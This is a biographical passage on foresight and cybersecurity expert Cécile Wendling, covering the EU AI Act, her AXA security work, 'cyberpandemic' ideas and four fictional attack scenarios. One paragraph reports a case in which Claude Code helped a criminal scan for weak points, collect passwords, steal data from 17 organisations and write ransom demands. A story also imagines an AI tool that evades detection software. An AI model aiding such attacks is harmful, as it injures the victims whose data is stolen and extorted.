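The EU later went beyond guidelines with the AI Act, a binding law in force since 1 August 2024. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, Smuha, who had coordinated the expert group, contrasts the Act with the ethics guidelines common elsewhere. The Act's *Recital 27* lists the group's seven requirements as non-binding principles, and under *Recital 7* the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. Recitals explain a law and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties of their own. The articles on high-risk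 systems impose duties on human oversight, data governance, transparency and robustness, which overlap with much of the group's list. The Act leaves environmental well-being largely to voluntary codes.

The Act's Annex III classes AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk, but it does not list car insurance, from which Wendling took most of her examples. The high-risk rules come fairly close to the imposed standard she wanted, since they apply to every insurer in the market, although they regulate how companies build and supervise such systems and do not ban particular variables. AXA now has a group policy with minimum requirements for complying with the Act, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. The high-risk obligations now apply from 2 December 2027, later than insurers expected, because of the amendments described in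 Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

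## Security strategy at AXA, then independent work and teaching

Wendling moved from foresight to AXA Group Security in 2019 or 2020, most likely around the start of 2020. Her 2019 biography for Les Rencontres économiques still lists her as group head of foresight. *Présentation des membres de l'Agora 41* (2020), a booklet from ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, lists her in the security post, and EuroSIMA dates Olivier Desbiey's time as head of foresight from the same year. However, Marie Bogataj signed the foreword to AXA Research Fund's *Building Cyber Resilience* (2021) as head of both the fund and "Group Foresight", so Desbiey may have led the team and reported to her.

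Wendling's new job went by two titles. *We need preventive measures to prevent cyber crises* (Caulier, 2021), an interview from March, used both on the same page: "Security Strategy and Security Awareness" and "Security Strategy, Anticipation of Threats and Research". An AXA article used the first in September, and the programme of an OECD panel on 18 October used the second. Since both were in use at the same time, the titles probably differed because the job had more parts than fitted into one, not because of a promotion or a reorganisation.

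According to ANSSI, she ran the group's security strategy, which she based on threat anticipation and research into innovations that could affect security. Threat anticipation applies foresight to deliberate harm, such as cyberattacks, so that a company can prepare its defences. "Awareness" usually means teaching employees to protect themselves, for example by recognising fraudulent emails. Her colleague Mathieu Cousin had led the threat anticipation work since 1 January 2020, so she was probably responsible for the strategy as a whole.

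Threat anticipation differs from Wendling's earlier work on driverless cars or smart cities mainly because it deals with an opponent who adapts. A criminal who finds one entrance closed will try another. Wendling told Caulier that scenarios never stay valid for long and that her team had to keep updating them.

She described two kinds of exercise. One, a "control tower", was daily monitoring of many subjects, including what a quantum computer could do in a cyberattack. The other tested practical situations, such as handling an attack during a lockdown or going back to pen and paper. The work needed both "geeks" looking two months ahead and actuaries estimating long-term risk, and she found it hard to connect the two. Actuaries want stable categories and years of data, but a threat analyst's categories can be out of date within a month.

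### The "cyberpandemic"

Wendling used the term "cyberpandemic" for a major cyber event with worldwide economic and physical effects comparable to those of Covid-19. She thought one was "quite possible". It would connect several crises, so companies had to study scenarios with more than one hazard. Her example was Lebanon, where an economic crisis, the pandemic and the explosion in Beirut's port came together.

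Lebanon is a better example of crises that coincide than of crises that cause each other, since the pandemic didn't cause the port explosion. A cyberpandemic would probably involve both kinds. An attack on payment systems could leave lorries without fuel and then hospitals without supplies, and a heatwave might happen to arrive in the same week. A company can trace a chain of causes in advance and look for a link to break, but it can do little about coincidences except keep some staff, money and time in reserve.

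Wendling wanted insurers and security experts to agree on terms first. People used "cyber event" for server crashes, storms and deliberate attacks, whether by lone individuals, organised criminals, ideological groups or foreign states. Without common categories, an insurer can't compare threats over time or say which ones a policy covers.

Public education came next. During the pandemic, governments had taught people to wash their hands and keep their distance, but cybersecurity was still "a fairly secret field", in which few people heard about attacks on companies or knew basic precautions such as regular backups. Wendling argued that people who don't know about a risk can neither prevent it nor insure against it.

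The comparison with hygiene fits a stolen password better than a flaw in a supplier's software. The NotPetya malware of 2017 reached many companies through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and employees could not have made that update safe by being careful. Backups would have helped the companies recover.

She also called for new laws. She thought cyber risks would require something like the compulsory insurance that covers damage drivers may do to others. For a cyberpandemic, she suggested a pool in which insurers and the state share the losses, as they do for major natural disasters. AXA Research Fund explains in its foreword that insurers can't manage alone because cyber risk is systemic, which undermines the pooling and diversification on which insurance depends.

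An invented example shows how large this problem is. An insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing €100,000 to an attack. If the attacks are unrelated, the insurer pays about 100 claims a year, or €10 million, and hardly ever more than 130. If instead all the losses come from one flaw in software that every customer uses, and attackers exploit it in one year out of a hundred, the insurer pays nothing for 99 years and €1 billion in the other. The yearly average is still €10 million, but the bad year will bankrupt an insurer that sets its premiums by that average.

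AXA stood to gain from both proposals, because compulsory insurance would bring in customers and a public pool would take over some of the largest losses. The case for the pool is still strong, since governments would probably have to pay for much of such a disaster anyway and could at least agree on the terms beforehand.

### Four stories about future attacks

*Anticipating the Future of Cyber-attacks* (Wendling, Cousin and Ducos, September 2021) uses short fictional stories to explore possible attacks. Lou-Anne Ducos was a master's student and an intern in the threat anticipation team. Each story has an invented headline from the future, puts "you" in the middle of an incident, and is followed by advice. The subtitle mentions three scenarios, but the article has four. The AXA Research Fund included the scenarios in its winter 2021 report on the grounds that forecasting treats the future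 as a logical continuation of the present, while science fiction can bring up threats that ordinary methods miss.

In the story set in December 2023, a well-known criminal group falsely claims on social media that it has a company's customer data, publishes samples and demands a ransom within 24 hours. The company is about to complete a large merger. Its managers know there has been no attack, but they first say only that they are investigating a possible breach, and few people notice their second statement, which calls the samples fake. The share price falls. The deadline passes, nothing happens and everyone realises the claim was a lie, but the merger is already in trouble. The government then restricts social media and closes many accounts.

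The company is vulnerable because outsiders can't tell whether it or the criminals are telling the truth. Wendling and colleagues advise companies to monitor social media, prepare a communication plan, control all their channels centrally and give the press and public a way to verify official statements. Wendling had recommended similar preparations to emergency services in her OECD paper. But the story makes denial too easy, because real managers can rarely be sure within 24 hours that nobody has broken in. Intruders may stay hidden for months, and a firm denial that turns out to be wrong does more damage than a vague one.

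Something like the story happened soon afterwards, in January 2024, when a seller on a hacking forum offered data on what they described as almost 50 million Europcar customers. Europcar replied that the data were fake and that an AI tool had probably generated them. Wendling and her colleagues had anticipated the fake hack, but not how easy AI would make it to produce convincing samples. There was also less panic than they had expected, as journalists reported the claim and the denial together.

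In the scenario for September 2022, a patient learns from a doctor that the medical records system is down. Fires in the south-west and a hurricane on the east coast have destroyed data centres, and part of the country can't access its medical data. Digital services are vulnerable because they depend on buildings that can burn or flood. Wendling and colleagues cite a real fire at the French cloud company OVHcloud in March 2021 and recommend keeping copies of data in different places. Most of their other advice for this scenario, such as good passwords and secure remote access, protects against hackers rather than fires.

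This one was almost exactly on time. On 19 July 2022, during record heat in London, both data centres of the Guy's and St Thomas' hospital trust failed. Staff had to work on paper, and some systems were out of action for weeks. The two centres were close enough together to overheat on the same day. The article doesn't mention that copies in different places help only if those places don't share the same weather.

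The third story is set in June 2028. Its narrator, who has no computing skills, has turned to cybercrime after an economic crisis. A thirty-person team uses an AI tool from the dark web to attack a bank. The tool gets past the bank's detection software and finds five "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, which the team will use to steal data. The bank's defences are based on the assumption that a serious attack takes rare expertise. The recommended precautions are using AI to detect attacks and respond quickly, constantly searching for weaknesses, and sharing information about attacks with other companies in the same sector.

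Parts of this came true well before 2028. In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude Code tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and had threatened to publish it. The AI looked for weak points, collected passwords and helped to write the ransom demands. Wendling and her colleagues were right that AI would automate much of an attack, but it happened sooner than they expected. The case supports the plea for basic precautions in Wendling's interview better than it supports her story, because ordinary precautions can do a good deal against stolen passwords, whereas the criminals in the story succeed by using unknown flaws.

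AI can also find unknown flaws. In 2024, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the developers fixed it before it reached an official release.

In the story, criminals use AI to attack and the bank uses it to defend itself, but nobody attacks the bank's own AI. The winter 2021 report from the AXA Research Fund covers that danger in a separate article on the need to protect AI defences.

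The last story takes place in November 2031. A carmaker is about to launch a model it has developed in secret for fifteen years when a rival presents an identical one. An intern guesses what happened. Years earlier, thieves took servers from the carmaker's IT provider. Nobody worried, because backups kept the business running and consultants said the encrypted data would take about 100 years to decrypt. The rival's government may since have read everything with a quantum computer. The carmaker had heard of encryption that resists such machines but found it too expensive.

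A secret can outlive the encryption protecting it. Security specialists often express this risk as a sum. If a design must stay secret for ten years and the company needs five years to replace its encryption, a quantum computer that arrives in less than fifteen years is already a problem. Wendling and colleagues advise moving to quantum-resistant encryption and keeping track of every breach whose data someone might decrypt later. Tracking breaches costs much less, and with such a record the carmaker would have known which designs to regard as lost. Extra copies, the remedy for fires, also have a drawback. They give thieves more places to steal from, and they let a company carry on after a theft as if nothing serious had happened.

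As of December 2026, there was no documented case of an attacker using a quantum computer to read stolen data. In August 2024, the US standards agency NIST published its first three standards for encryption meant to resist quantum computers, so companies no longer have to pick a method on their own. The article's advice to change early still makes sense, because new encryption can't protect data that thieves have already copied.

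### ENISA and Agora 41

While at AXA, Wendling also advised two public cybersecurity agencies. One was ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, whose *AG Members 2020-2023* lists her in its advisory group as an industry member representing AXA.

In 2020, ANSSI included Wendling among the members of Agora 41, a think tank it had set up for free discussion across disciplines. Other members included a former chief of the French armed forces, a curator at the Louvre, a professor of medicine, a war reporter and a film producer. She had complained that risk agencies make little use of social scientists, so she was probably glad of this mix. Polytechnique Insights also mentions her membership, but neither source gives its end date or describes her work there.

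### After AXA

Wendling left AXA sometime after October 2021, the date of the OECD panel. SOIF's biography of her describes both AXA posts as former. It is undated but mentions her work at the Crisis Lab, which opened in 2023, so it dates from that year or later. The ENISA list doesn't help much, because it may give each member's employer at the start of the term.

She now runs Pan-or-amiques, a foresight consultancy, though the public biographies name none of its clients. Futuribles' *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) confirms that she heads the firm and lists her on the think tank's scientific council, a group of volunteer experts. She was on Futuribles' board in 2020. According to Futuribles' *WENDLING Cécile*, her expertise is in anticipating risks and crises.

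She is also an associate researcher in the CSO's Crisis Lab, founded by Olivier Borraz, with whom she had studied nuclear accidents after Fukushima. Borraz explains the lab's purpose in *Culture de crise* (2023), a newsletter from IHEMI, the French interior ministry's training institute. He argues that crises now follow and overlap each other so quickly that organisations can't treat them as exceptions, yet plans and exercises still assume a sudden event that runs its course. Most exercises, he says, check whether people can follow the plan, and few put them in a situation for which there is no plan.

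The lab therefore combines research, experiments and teaching. Borraz wants students to collect information quickly, make do with what they have and accept that they won't know everything. He also wants organisations to keep looking ahead during a crisis, when most are too busy with the present. In May 2023 the interior ministry's civil protection department signed a three-year agreement with Sciences Po that lets it send the lab questions for social scientists to study. Borraz described the agreement as a break with the past, since officials and crisis researchers had long worked apart. The lab also has a partnership with a university chair financed by the AXA Research Fund, and they plan to work together on cybersecurity and hospital crises.

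Borraz doesn't mention Wendling in the article, and her projects at the lab are not public, but her interests fit the lab well. The AXA stories put readers into situations without a plan. The lab aims to do the same with crisis managers, who would also have to act and deal with the consequences.

According to SOIF, she is also a reservist and takes part as a civilian expert in crisis management exercises of the CRR-FR, a French headquarters that can command troops for NATO. In this role she works on the problem of her 2010 study, how soldiers and civilians can plan together.

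### Teaching and recent writing

Wendling has taught at Sciences Po since at least 2019, when her courses were on foresight methods and the digital transformation of companies. SOIF says she has also taught at the Sorbonne, in HEC's executive education programme and at the INSP, the school for senior French civil servants. The INSP replaced the École nationale d'administration in 2022, so her teaching there must be recent. She lectures in French and English, and her subjects now include the sociology of risk and non-financial risks.

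Her recent publications are short. In January 2024 she wrote a note on a white paper about the future of cybersecurity, according to Futuribles' *News of the future*. Futuribles published four more of her pieces in 2025. Three were brief news items: *Ce que l'horizon promet* in April, one in June on an exhibition called *Le monde selon l'IA* ("The world according to AI"), and *La Venue de l'avenir* in July, which shares its title with a Cédric Klapisch film from that spring. In November she reviewed the European Commission's 2025 foresight report on making the EU more resilient in turbulent times.
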